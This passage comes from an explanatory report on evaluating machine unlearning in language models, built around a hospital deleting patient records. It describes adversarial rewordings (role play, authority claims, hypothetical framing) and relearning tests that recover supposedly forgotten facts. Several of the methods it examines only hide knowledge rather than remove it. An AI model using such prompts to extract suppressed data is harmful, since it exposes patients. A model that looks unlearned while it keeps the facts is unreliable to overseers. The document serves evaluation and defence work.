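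A model can also give a wrong answer while it still assigns the right one almost the same probability. These tests usually take the most probable wording, so a small change in probability can remove a fact from the output. The fact may reappear if the hospital's software picks words with some randomness, as chatbots often do.

### The truth ratio and forget quality

*TOFU*'s truth ratio compares how likely the model finds right and wrong answers, whichever one it would actually give. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers that kept its form but changed the fact. The ratio is

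R = average of P(wrong)^(1/n) / P(paraphrase)^(1/n)

where P is the probability the model gives to an answer and n is the number of tokens in that answer. As in SimNPO, the power 1/n stops length from affecting the result. If a typical token has a probability of 0.6 in the right answer and 0.3 in the wrong ones, R is 0.5. The paraphrase is there because training inflates the probability of the exact wording it used.

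Forget quality then compares the unlearned model with a retrained one:

1. Software calculates R for every question in the forget set, once for each model.
2. For every possible value of R, it works out the share of each model's results that fall below that value.
3. It finds the largest difference between the two shares.
4. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of results came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality.

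A forget quality of 0.92 means that the test found no clear difference, not that 92% of the information has gone. A small test can easily miss real differences. The smallest TOFU forget set has 40 questions about two authors, and its scores are as follows.

| Largest difference | Forget quality |
|---|---|
| 3 questions of 40 | Above 0.99 |
| 5 of 40 | 0.92 |
| 6 of 40 | 0.77 |
| 12 of 40 | 0.054 |
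| 15 of 40 | 0.007 |

A model could leak five facts outright, match the retrained model on the other 35 questions and still score 0.92. With 12 leaked facts, it could still pass the usual threshold of 0.05. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* reports a score of 0.0068 for the original Llama 3.2 3B, which corresponds to a difference of 15 questions. On this forget set, only three questions separate a model that has unlearned nothing from one that passes. The problem would be worse for a single patient with only six questions in the set, because the test could not detect a difference of fewer than five.

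The score also depends on which wording counts as the correct answer. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025), Cho, Hwang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B forget two authors. Forget quality, measured on a logarithmic scale where zero is best, improved from −20.7 to −5.0, yet the model still gave some of the original answers word for word. When the researchers recalculated the score using the original wording instead of paraphrases, it was −31.1. The model clearly failed the test even at −5.0, but an engineer who looked only at the improvement would think the method was working.

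Cho and colleagues propose a different comparison. They draw 100 answers per question from both the unlearned model and the retrained one, and measure how unlikely each model's answers are under the other. By this measure, many methods left the model further from the retrained one than it had been before unlearning. This does not show that those models kept the information, because a model that had forgotten all of it but refused to answer would also score badly. A retrained model would normally guess.

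Both comparisons require a retrained model. A hospital that had one could use it instead of the unlearned model, so these measures are mainly useful for research, or for trying out a method on a few test cases before relying on it. *TOFU* also tests only whether a model forgets everything about a person, not whether it forgets a single fact about them or loses a behaviour such as a bias.

### Membership inference

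Membership inference works because a model usually predicts its training text better than new text. In the simplest version, the tester measures the model's error on the forgotten records and on similar records that were not in its training data, then checks how well the error separates the two groups. The comparison records must closely match the forgotten ones. If the forgotten notes are from 2019 and the others from 2024, the test may detect changes in drugs and abbreviations rather than memorization.

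Membership inference is the most relevant standard measure when a patient withdraws consent, because it tests for traces of the record itself. It can still miss a leaked fact, since unlearning may raise the error on a note's exact wording enough that the attack no longer detects the note, while the model still answers questions about the patient's diagnosis. The result is also an average over many records, so it is little guide to whether one patient's handful of notes has been forgotten.

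Stronger attacks can assess individual records, but they require a lot of computation. *TOFU* reports that the guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition involved training and unlearning more than 500 copies of a model, which it describes as too computationally demanding for language models.

Unlearning can leave traces in a model. Mou, in a Stanford student paper, looked for such traces in 258 models unlearned with four common methods, and could identify examples from the forget set with up to 99% accuracy, though the average may be much lower. An attacker might therefore learn which patients had asked a hospital to delete their data, which is information the original model did not contain.

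### Why multiple-choice and free-text results disagree

Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives the right option the highest score. It is easy to measure, and medical exams provide thousands of ready-made questions. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan and colleagues compared it with scores on free-text answers for 12 methods that remove hazardous biological knowledge from Llama 3 8B. They scored each free-text answer by whether it agreed with the original model's answer.

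The two kinds of test disagreed for several reasons. One is that multiple-choice scoring cannot distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that produces nonsense, because it uses only the model's scores for the letters A to D. On a sample question, the model chose the wrong option after NPO or RMU, which counts as successful forgetting, but it produced nonsense when it had to write an answer.

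Refusal training has the opposite problem, because a model trained to say "I don't know" cannot do so when it must choose one of four answers, and it often picks the right one. Refusal methods therefore looked weakest on multiple choice. Their results varied much more in free text, where refusal training with DPO was the best of these methods.

Multiple-choice options also show the model the answer, so it might recognise "apixaban" in a list of four drugs without ever naming it unprompted. For a patient's record, recognising the information and recalling it both count as leakage. For an outdated treatment rule, the free-text answer matters more, since clinicians rarely give the model a list of options.

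Measured utility also depends on the type of test. NPO and RMU did about equally well on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but NPO did much worse at following written instructions and solving maths word problems. A hospital that relied on exam questions could therefore fail to notice that a model can't write a discharge summary.

A simple control question can reveal this kind of damage. The newspaper report *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026) describes a benchmark that researchers at Hefei University of Technology in China built for models that read images, using 1,000 invented people and a set of medical eye images. When the researchers asked one unlearned model where a forgotten person lived, it repeated a single word. It gave the same word when they asked about the person's hair colour, which was visible in the photo. Answering that question required no memory of the person, so the model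 was damaged. A hospital could test a text model the same way by including a short note in the question and asking the model what the note contains.

### Rewording the question until the model answers

The most direct recent test of suppression comes from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on TOFU's 200 invented authors and then applied six unlearning methods. The same researchers summarised the study on Microsoft Research's blog on 30 November 2026, in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

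Two of the methods keep the model's weights unchanged and add material to each question to steer the model away from the forgotten authors. Their forget quality fell as the forget set grew, to 0.001 and 0.006 with 20 authors. The other four methods, NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU, change the weights. On forget sets of 2, 10 and 20 authors, the first three scored between 0.919 and 0.999, and RMU scored between 0.466 and 0.765.

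Gupta and colleagues then questioned these four models about the two authors in the smallest forget set. Another language model rewrote each of the 40 questions in eight general styles, such as role play, claims of authority and hypothetical framing, and revised the question and tried again if an attempt failed. A separate model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

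| Model | Forget quality, two authors | Responses counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | Not reported | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The forget quality scores differ by only about three questions out of 40, so they barely rank the methods. The leak rates look bad, since three methods with almost perfect forget quality leaked nearly as often as the model with no unlearning. RMU did worst. This agrees with earlier results from Fan and colleagues, who found that methods that scramble activations are more vulnerable to manipulated questions than NPO and similar methods. They suspect that NPO resists these questions partly because it damages the model's ability to write.

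The true amount of leakage is probably lower than the table suggests. The study has no leak rate for a retrained model, which might well exceed the 0.2 threshold often. The judge's scores had a 0.92 correlation with text overlap, and a retrained Llama 3.2 3B's answers overlap about 40% with the reference answers. Repeated attempts also give a lenient judge more chances to find a leak.

The study's own check supports this. One of the researchers read ten responses without seeing the judge's decisions and agreed with the judge on seven. The judge had counted two false answers as leaks, including one that gave entirely wrong professions for an author's parents, and had narrowly missed one real disclosure. Some correct answers were also easy to guess. The paper's main example is the birthplace of an author surnamed Al-Kuwaiti, who was born in Kuwait City.

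Other answers are hard to explain unless the model still remembered the authors. In three of the ten responses, it repeated a long reference sentence word for word, and one of these named the author's literary prize. The study therefore shows that a model can have good forget quality and still contain suppressed facts, but it does not establish how many. Running the same questions on a model retrained without the authors' data would give a much better estimate.

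The leak rate also varied with the style of question and was lowest, at 45% to 70%, for questions labelled multiple choice. These rates measure something different from the multiple-choice accuracy described above, because the judge scored written responses and at least one of these questions offered no options.

Plain translation appeared to recover very little. Gupta and colleagues asked the 40 questions in seven other languages, and only 2.95% of 1,116 responses counted as leaks. However, they measured leaks by text overlap with reference answers. If those answers stayed in English, an answer in Japanese would score close to zero whatever it revealed. The leak rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which fits this explanation. The rates were also almost identical for all four methods. The low overall figure therefore offers little reassurance to a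 hospital with multilingual staff.

### Inferring a deleted fact from related ones

A model may give no sign of a deleted fact and still state other facts from which someone can work it out. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, measured this in a study presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They used Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and chose 200 facts that each model knew from a public database of general knowledge. After unlearning those facts, they tested the models as follows:

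1. Software asked the model about related facts, up to three links away from the deleted one, and let it answer "yes", "no" or "unknown".
2. It kept the facts that the model affirmed with enough confidence.
3. A stronger language model saw only those facts and rated how well they supported the deleted one, from 0 to 5.

The effectiveness of unlearning is the average of

(rating before − rating after) / rating before

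so a fall from 4 to 1 gives 0.75. Wei and colleagues compared this with a score based on the deleted fact alone. In most cases, effectiveness was at least 20% lower once they counted related facts, and in more than half it was over 30% lower. Some of the largest falls mean little, because they start from scores near zero. In one setting, for instance, effectiveness fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. A clearer case is NPO on Llama, where it fell from 0.69 to 0.59 while 94% of the model's answers about other nearby facts stayed the same.

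One deleted fact was that an architecture firm had designed a building in Toronto. The model no longer stated this confidently, but it still linked the firm to a property company and the company to the building. These two facts make the deleted one plausible without proving it. On 50 test cases, the judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students, so the connections it identified were probably real.

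If a patient asks a hospital to delete an HIV diagnosis but keep the rest of the record, the drug list may still include antiretrovirals. The model could then output the diagnosis even if unlearning had removed every trace of the original entry. A model retrained without that entry would do the same, so by the usual standard the method worked, but the forget set was too small for what the patient wanted.

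Deleting the related facts as well would protect the patient better but remove information that doctors need. Wei and colleagues found that methods that preserved nearby knowledge also tended to leave ways to recover the deleted fact. Deleting a patient's whole record mostly removes this problem, unless relatives' notes or other documents mention the patient.

### Traces in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and unlearning may remove knowledge only from the answer. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from a reasoning version of Llama with eight billion weights. A judge model classified the written reasoning, which in 19.7% of cases contained relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right answer. Telling the model to skip its reasoning did not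 reliably solve the problem.

The 19.7% counts any relevant fact, even one that a model without the hazardous knowledge might know, so it is an upper estimate of leakage. The evidence of side effects was clearer, as both RMU and NPO substantially reduced a larger reasoning model's performance on hard maths and science questions, with NPO reducing it to zero.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) caution against treating the gap between a model's reasoning and its answers as a measure of hidden memory. In a smaller study, *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, they taught a reasoning model about 60 invented authors, each with a distinctive phrase, and then applied NPO to the answers alone. Given the first six tokens of a phrase, the model completed it in 60% of its answers and 83% of its reasoning, a gap of 23 percentage points.

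The researchers then replaced the reasoning with a short neutral sentence and left the weights unchanged. The answer rate dropped from 60% to 37%, but in a second training run the same replacement raised it to 100%. The size of the gap therefore depends on the text the model has just written as well as on the knowledge it retains. With another model, the gap was −92 points, largely because the software could not find where the reasoning ended.

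Li and colleagues conclude that a gap neither proves nor rules out hidden memory in the weights. That seems right for the gap, but the 83% is stronger evidence of hidden memory. The question supplied only the start of an invented phrase, so the rest must have come from the weights. If a hospital's model wrote in its reasoning a patient's diagnosis that it was supposed to have unlearned, the hospital would have to treat that as residual leakage, whatever the final answer said.

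Newer work scores the reasoning and the answer separately. *CiPO* (2026) rates how far the reasoning reconstructs the forgotten fact, and *REDaCT* (2026) defines success as removing the material's influence from both. A hospital should also check its logs, because software may store reasoning it never shows to the clinician.

### When suppression may be enough

A hospital could argue that it does not need full removal, because users can only send questions if it keeps the weights on its own servers. Staff log in under their own names, and the hospital can limit and review what they ask. It would probably notice someone trying dozens of strange rewordings. An employee would also lack the help the software had in the study by Gupta and colleagues, where the judge could recognise a correct answer because it had trained on the invented authors.

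This reply is somewhat convincing for elaborate attacks, but less so for ordinary questions. In the same study, the most direct questions had a leak rate of 77.5% to 82.5%, about as high as most of the elaborate ones. Each question that Wei and colleagues used to find related facts would look harmless in a log. A model can also leak information in its written reasoning without a specially designed prompt. Monitoring can identify the person who obtained a patient's diagnosis, but usually only after the model has disclosed it.

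How useful suppression is depends on what the hospital wants the model to unlearn. Blocking an unreliable diagnosis code may be enough, as with STEU. Nobody is trying to extract an outdated treatment rule, so suppression could work there too, if the model gives the current advice however clinicians phrase the question. The same applies to a bias, which the hospital should test with reworded cases, including some that imply the patient's sex without stating it.

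A withdrawn patient record needs more testing. The EDPB's test also covers ordinary queries, so restricting access to the weights is not enough. The hospital would at least need to show that direct, reworded and related questions reveal no more about the patient than the same questions put to a model trained without the record. It can first try this with an invented patient by training a test copy of the model on the patient's notes, unlearning them, and comparing its answers with those of a second copy trained without them.

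## Tests that train the unlearned model further

Asking a model questions tests only its current version, and a hospital's model soon changes. Porter and colleagues describe clinical AI as continuously updated, with recalibration, repeated fine-tuning and safety patches that a hospital using a vendor's model may only partly see. During the COVID-19 pandemic, treatment advice changed so fast that a model could become unsafe within months. Each time engineers fine-tune a model on new notes or guidelines, they also change the weights that unlearning adjusted. If the unlearning only suppressed a patient's record, a routine update might accidentally bring it back. The checks that Porter and colleagues suggest running after unlearning do not cover this risk.

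### The trouble with teaching the material again

The simplest relearning test trains the unlearned model on the forget set and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns. *BLADE* (2026) ran this test on TOFU's fictional authors, and the unlearning from both its own method and a competing one weakened after one pass through the forget set. Such a result is hard to interpret, because the same training would teach the answers to a model that had never known them.

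It helps to give the same further training to a model retrained without the forgotten data, because only recovery beyond that model's counts as relearning. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training quickly regained the forgotten answers. The paper's own method resisted this better, though not as well as retraining.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) offers a cleaner solution, which is to test the model on facts that the further training did not contain.

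### How the Deeb and Roger test works

1. The testers collect facts that the model knows, chosen so that none of them helps anyone guess another. They split these at random into five equal groups.
2. They unlearn all five groups.
3. They train the unlearned model on four of the groups, together called T.
4. They examine it on the fifth group, V, which it has not seen since the unlearning.
5. They give the original model the same training and the same examination.

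The result is the recovery rate:

accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after training on T

The training cannot supply the answers in V, because nothing in T bears on them. If the model now gets them right, the answers must have already been in its weights, and the unlearning had only suppressed them. Training on T can bring them out because the same unlearning hid both groups, and reversing it for one tends to reverse it for the other. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) observed something similar in small models with interpretable weights, where further training mostly moved the weights back along the path the erasure had taken.

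Deeb and Roger also give an exact definition of removal. Let θ be the weights before unlearning, U(θ) the weights afterwards, and Y the answer to one question. Unlearning has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the answer had been different, the weights after unlearning would look the same, apart from the chance effects of training. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so accuracy on V serves as a stand-in. High accuracy proves that the information is there, while accuracy close to guessing suggests that little remains.

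### A worked example with invented patients

Suppose a hospital tests an unlearning method by inventing 500 patients in a drug trial and assigning each one at random to arm A, B, C or D. It fine-tunes a test copy of its model on their notes and then unlearns all 500. Next, it trains the unlearned model on 400 of the patients and asks it which arm each of the other 100 was in. Because the assignment was random, knowing the arms of the 400 doesn't help predict the arms of the other 100.

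| Model | Correct before training on the 400 | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 98 |
| Unlearned with method 1 | 27 | 80 |
| Unlearned with method 2 | 27 | 29 |
| Never taught any of the patients | 25 | 28 |

The two methods look equally good before the further training. Afterwards, the model unlearned with method 1 answers 80 of the 100 questions correctly. The training alone cannot explain this, because the model that never knew the patients gets only 28 right after the same training. Method 1 had therefore suppressed most of the information. Method 2 shows no sign of suppression, but with only 100 questions, a difference of up to about 12 correct answers could be due to chance.

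The last row is the control, and it matters more when the facts are not random. If the hospital instead asked which anticoagulant each patient took, training on 400 patients would teach any model that most took apixaban, and the control might get 70 right. A score of 75 for an unlearned model would then be weak evidence of a leak, but without the control it would look like a serious one.

### What the 2024 test found

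Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts, mainly with Llama 3 8B.

| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, with different subjects in each group | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity, filtered from 3,260 questions to 785 to remove overlap | Pretraining |
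| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people, generated at random | Fine-tuning |

They tested RMU, gradient difference and training on random incorrect answers, with settings that reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. They used plain sentences for unlearning and four-option questions for retraining and testing.

On the three pretrained datasets, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, so most of the information had stayed in the weights. On the Years dataset, even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, retraining still brought back much of what the model was meant to forget.

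The 88% is a ratio of accuracies, which include lucky guesses. If the original model scores 65% and the unlearned model recovers to 57.2%, the recovery rate is 88%. But guessing alone would give 25%, so a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 38%. After subtracting 25 points from both scores, the unlearned model has regained 32.2 of the 40 points that reflect knowledge, or about 80%.

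For the birthdays, recovery was again high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same training. If the original model got nearly all of them right, as models fine-tuned on these birthdays usually do, this test could detect little remaining knowledge after either of those two methods.

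Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can overstate how well a method removes pretrained knowledge. The result is mildly encouraging for a hospital, because its model learned patients' notes through fine-tuning. An outdated treatment rule from the base model is more like the pretrained facts, so the 88% figure is the relevant one for it.

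The encouraging result comes from only one dataset, and a birth year is much simpler than a patient's history. The result was also sensitive to a small mistake: the first version of the dataset accidentally gave some names two different birthdays, and retraining then recovered the information after unlearning. The researchers fixed this after a reviewer's question, and the result reversed for two of the three methods. Roger still reports in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, an essay on the first version, that no method came close to halving accuracy on any dataset.

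Fine-tuned facts can also come back if the unlearning leaves them in part of the model. Deeb and Roger tested this by teaching a model the birthdays with only the first half of its layers trainable, then unlearning some of them with only the second half trainable. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays but stayed at 82% on other invented birthdays. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%. This is a concern for anyone who unlearns patient records by changing a few layers, as Davoudi and colleagues did with layer 7.

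### What the test can miss

A low recovery rate does not prove that the knowledge was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, recovering the facts in T might not recover those in V. The test also works only if knowing some of the facts does not help anyone guess the others, so it does not suit skills such as interpreting a blood test. A learned bias is unsuitable too, because it would be hard to split into two independent halves.

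One reader of Roger's essay argued that the test might be too strict. Removing everything about a famous series of novels could leave such a distinctive gap that a little training on related text would let the model infer the rest. Roger replied that such a gap would give little reassurance, since someone misusing the model could exploit it too. The objection is weak for random facts, because a model cannot infer a randomly assigned trial arm from related text. It is stronger for knowledge of a disease, because a model could use the facts it was retrained on to infer some of the others.

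### How later methods score

Methods published since 2024 do much better on the same kind of test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B and three sets of facts learned in pretraining. The table compares RMU with the paper's strongest combination of techniques for resisting relearning. It gives accuracy on V before and after training on T.

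| Facts | Original model | RMU | Strongest combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 25.9% → 30.9% |
| Hazardous biology | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 25.9% → 31.6% |

With the new combination, accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, and general knowledge fell by at most slightly more than one point. By the developers' own account, then, the 2024 result no longer holds for every method. But a developer's test can be too weak. Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of training settings on one method designed to resist further training, and fully recovered the facts.

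Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) included the birthdays in their tests in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*. Their method cut accuracy from 99.3% to 36.9%, and retraining raised it only to 43.9%. After five older methods, retraining raised accuracy to between 73.8% and 88.5%. Their version of gradient difference had left accuracy at 64.9% before any retraining, so it had not unlearned the birthdays properly. This may explain why their result seems to contradict Deeb and Roger's finding for that method.

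*Unlearning That Lasts* tested its own method by training the unlearned model on two of five forgotten topics. The model then answered nine of 60 questions about the other three.

Not every new method does so well. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, which originally scored 64.8% on hazardous biology. Gradient ascent cut this to 38.9%, but 25 steps of further training brought it back to 61.0%. With the paper's own method, accuracy reached 58.4% after 100 steps. That is 84% of the way from guessing to the original score, though the paper describes it as still substantially suppressed. Some of the recovery may be new learning, since the full set of biology questions contains overlapping facts.

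*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) notes that, besides training on such closely related facts, researchers have brought removed information back by training on unrelated text or by storing the weights at lower precision.

### The 2025 critique

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many recovery tests add information to the model and then count that information as leaked.

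Their clearest evidence comes from TOFU, a dataset about 200 invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors and trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on up to 500 of the questions. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it could not have known the authors, yet its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly. The authors' details are supposed to be independent, but the questions evidently share patterns that a model can learn. Perhaps the wrong options were recognisable. A researcher who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would probably have attributed it to relearning.

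Feng and colleagues have a similar concern about prompts that software optimises to draw out removed knowledge. One 100-token prompt raised an unlearned model's accuracy to about 55% on nearly 1,300 biology questions. They calculate that picking out that many right answers takes about 1,430 bits and that 100 tokens can hold about 1,500, so the prompt itself could in principle contain the answers.

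The calculation proves less than it seems to, because the software had seen fewer than ten of the questions. It could have put the other answers into the prompt only by getting them from a model. But the procedure did use the original model, which knew many of them, and a second experiment shows that answers can pass from a model into a prompt. The researchers trained a small Llama model on the test until it had memorised the answers, then used that model to optimise a prompt. The same prompt raised the accuracy of a copy without this training from 39.9% to 53.8%.

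The measured recovery also depends on how the answers are scored. After further training, unlearned models regained nearly all their accuracy when the researchers took the most probable letter, A to D, as the model's answer. The models regained much less when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' full text instead, particularly after NPO. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore be a renewed ability to handle multiple-choice questions.

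The critique does not account for every recovery. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which RMU had cut a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set, too few to teach the model hundreds of answers, raised it to 62.4%.

They propose two principles for better tests:

- **Minimal information injection.** A test should add as little information to the model as possible, and researchers should report how much it could have added.
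- **Downstream task awareness.** A test should cover the ways people will really use the model, including written answers.

They also recommend checking whether a model can still reproduce a forgotten text from a much shorter prompt. If it can, the unlearning has failed, but a negative result doesn't show that the unlearning worked.

Deeb and Roger's design largely meets the first principle, since it keeps the training facts separate from the test facts. For the birthdays, they also confirmed this with a model that had never learned them. No comparable model lacks the pretrained facts, so for those they relied on filtering out related questions. Better guessing may explain some of the 88%, particularly for MMLU, where a model can reason its way to many answers, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

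The design follows the second principle less well. Unlearning from plain sentences was a good precaution, but both the retraining and the testing used multiple choice. A high recovery rate therefore does not show that the model would include the fact unprompted in a discharge summary. It is still a concern for a withdrawn patient record, where recognition also counts as leakage.

### What exists for medical models

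No relearning test on a medical language model appears to have been published. Davoudi and colleagues do not report one for *AMNESIA*, although they warn that a model with a good forgetting score may still hold recoverable information about patients. The closest evidence comes from general models that regained hazardous biology knowledge after further training. That knowledge is not about patients, and the models had learned it in pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

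*AMNESIA* already contains most of what such a test would need. Researchers could make a model unlearn the smallest forget set, which has 441 patients, then train it again on 353 of them and test it on the other 88. The control would be a model fine-tuned from the start without any of the 441. Most of the benchmark's questions concern diagnoses and treatments, which could be inferred from similar patients, so the test would need questions about details that couldn't be, such as an exact laboratory value. The control might still know some of the answers, since the notes are published.

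To check after every update that a deleted record has not returned, a hospital would have to keep questions and answers about the patient, which is the information it was supposed to delete. It could avoid this by using invented patients, keeping the test copy that had unlearned them and giving that copy every later update. If the test copy began to answer questions about the invented patients correctly again, and a control copy that had never seen them did not, the real record could be coming back too.

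## Tests that look inside the unlearned model

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine the numbers it computes before it answers, without training it further. This can reveal information that never reaches the output, and sometimes the point in the model where the answer disappears. These findings are hard to interpret because a model can contain information that doesn't affect its answers.

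### Activations, neurons and probes

A model's activations for each token are a list of numbers, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. In Llama 3 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. The activations vary with the text, while the weights stay the same.

Most layers include thousands of neurons. Each neuron reads the list, calculates a single number s, and uses it to scale a fixed list of its own, v. The model then adds the results together:

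new list = old list + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …

One neuron can contribute to many facts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John", both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A neuron that helps a hospital's model produce the word "warfarin" probably does so for thousands of patients, so an engineer could not disable it to remove only one patient's prescription.

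A probe is a small classifier that reads information from the activations. The simplest kind calculates

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

where a is the list of activations, p is the estimated probability that, say, the patient has diabetes, and w and b are numbers that the tester trains. The model's own weights do not change.

To test what health information a model encodes about a hospital's patients, the hospital could give it sentences that name a patient but state nothing about their health. It would train the probe on the activations for some patients and test it on others. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any set of labels for 200 patients, including random ones, so its accuracy on the patients it was trained on is very weak evidence of what the model encodes.

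### What a successful probe proves

A probe's high accuracy on new examples proves that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could probably detect from the activations whether a note describes a weekend admission, even if the day has no effect on the model's diagnosis. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations that carry it and check whether the model's answer changes.

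The information a probe detects may also come from the question. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested models instructed not to mention a concept. The models obeyed, but probes still detected the concept with an AUC of 0.86, so activations can carry something the model does not state. However, an instruction to avoid a concept usually names it, so some of the signal may reflect what the model had just read. The same doubt applies to a probe that reads a diagnosis from the activations for a patient's note, as in the test suggested for STEU.

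A probe's failure to find information is weaker evidence than a success, because a simple probe can miss information that a better one would find. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) trained a small network in a way that weakened its signal for one feature, and stronger probes could still find traces of the feature. The paper does not claim that language models behave the same way.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a design that makes a positive probe result more convincing. The researchers trained a model on sequences that follow artificial rules, then fine-tuned it on sequences in which some of those rules no longer appeared. They fitted the probe only on sequences with the kept rules and tested it on the deleted ones. Since the probe's own training taught it nothing about the deleted rules, it could succeed only if the model still represented them in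 the same way as the kept rules. Deeb and Roger separate the two groups of facts in their relearning test for much the same reason.

### Low scores from a broken answer format

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, comparing written answers, answer probabilities and probe results. The original Zephyr-7B model answered 66.5% of the questions correctly.

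After unlearning with RMU, the model's written answers were correct 14.3% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Most of its answers were not one of the letters A to D, so the researchers also checked which of the four letters the model assigned the highest probability, regardless of what it had written.

| RMU model's answer | Share of answers | Correct as written | Correct by most probable letter |
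|---|---|---|---|
| A valid letter | 37% | 38.7% | 38.9% |
| Anything else | 63% | None | 25.2% |
| All answers | 100% | 14.3% | 30.2% |

The broken format accounts for the score below 25%. If the model had retained the answers but formatted them badly, the right letter would often have been the most probable one. In the badly formatted answers, it was the most probable only as often as expected by chance. Jang and colleagues conclude that the bad format was probably not masking knowledge that the unlearned models retained.

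In a test of recovery, a change that only repaired the format could raise the score from 14% to about 30% without bringing back any knowledge. Jang and colleagues think that formatting explains many of the recoveries reported earlier. However, 38.7% of the valid answers were correct, which is clearly better than guessing. The model may have kept some knowledge, or the questions that got valid answers may have looked less like hazardous biology and so triggered less of the unlearning.

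The probes found no meaningful information after RMU. Jang and colleagues describe its removal of knowledge as robust, but that is hard to accept because RMU models regained most of their accuracy on facts left out of the relearning data. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note from 2024, describes RMU as flooding the activations with "junk" when the text is about a hazardous topic. This could explain the probe results, since a probe trained on those activations would find little even if the weights still held the facts.

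Another method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), looked about as good as RMU on the original questions, with accuracy near 30%, and about nine in ten of its answers had the right format. When the researchers presented the questions differently, without adding anything about biology, accuracy rose to 57.3%, and the probes' accuracy rose too. A probe's result applies only to the kind of question tested, because activations show what the model computes for one text, and the weights may hold facts that this text does not bring out.

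### Two ways that public models hide knowledge

The largest recent examination of this kind is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 23 November 2026), written as part of a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. Shone and Dunlap took publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and compared each model's neurons with those of the original model. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

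According to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the study tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Some of the models scored close to 25% by the usual method, which looks at the letter the model chooses. The researchers then left out the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

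That is strong evidence against removal, but it does not show how much knowledge remains. The original model may have answered some of the questions through general knowledge or clues in the wording. A model that had never studied cybersecurity would also rank the right answer first on those questions, perhaps well over 25% of the time. The nine other models may also retain the knowledge, since unlearning may have disturbed their probabilities as much as their written answers.

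The study found two main ways in which the knowledge was hidden.

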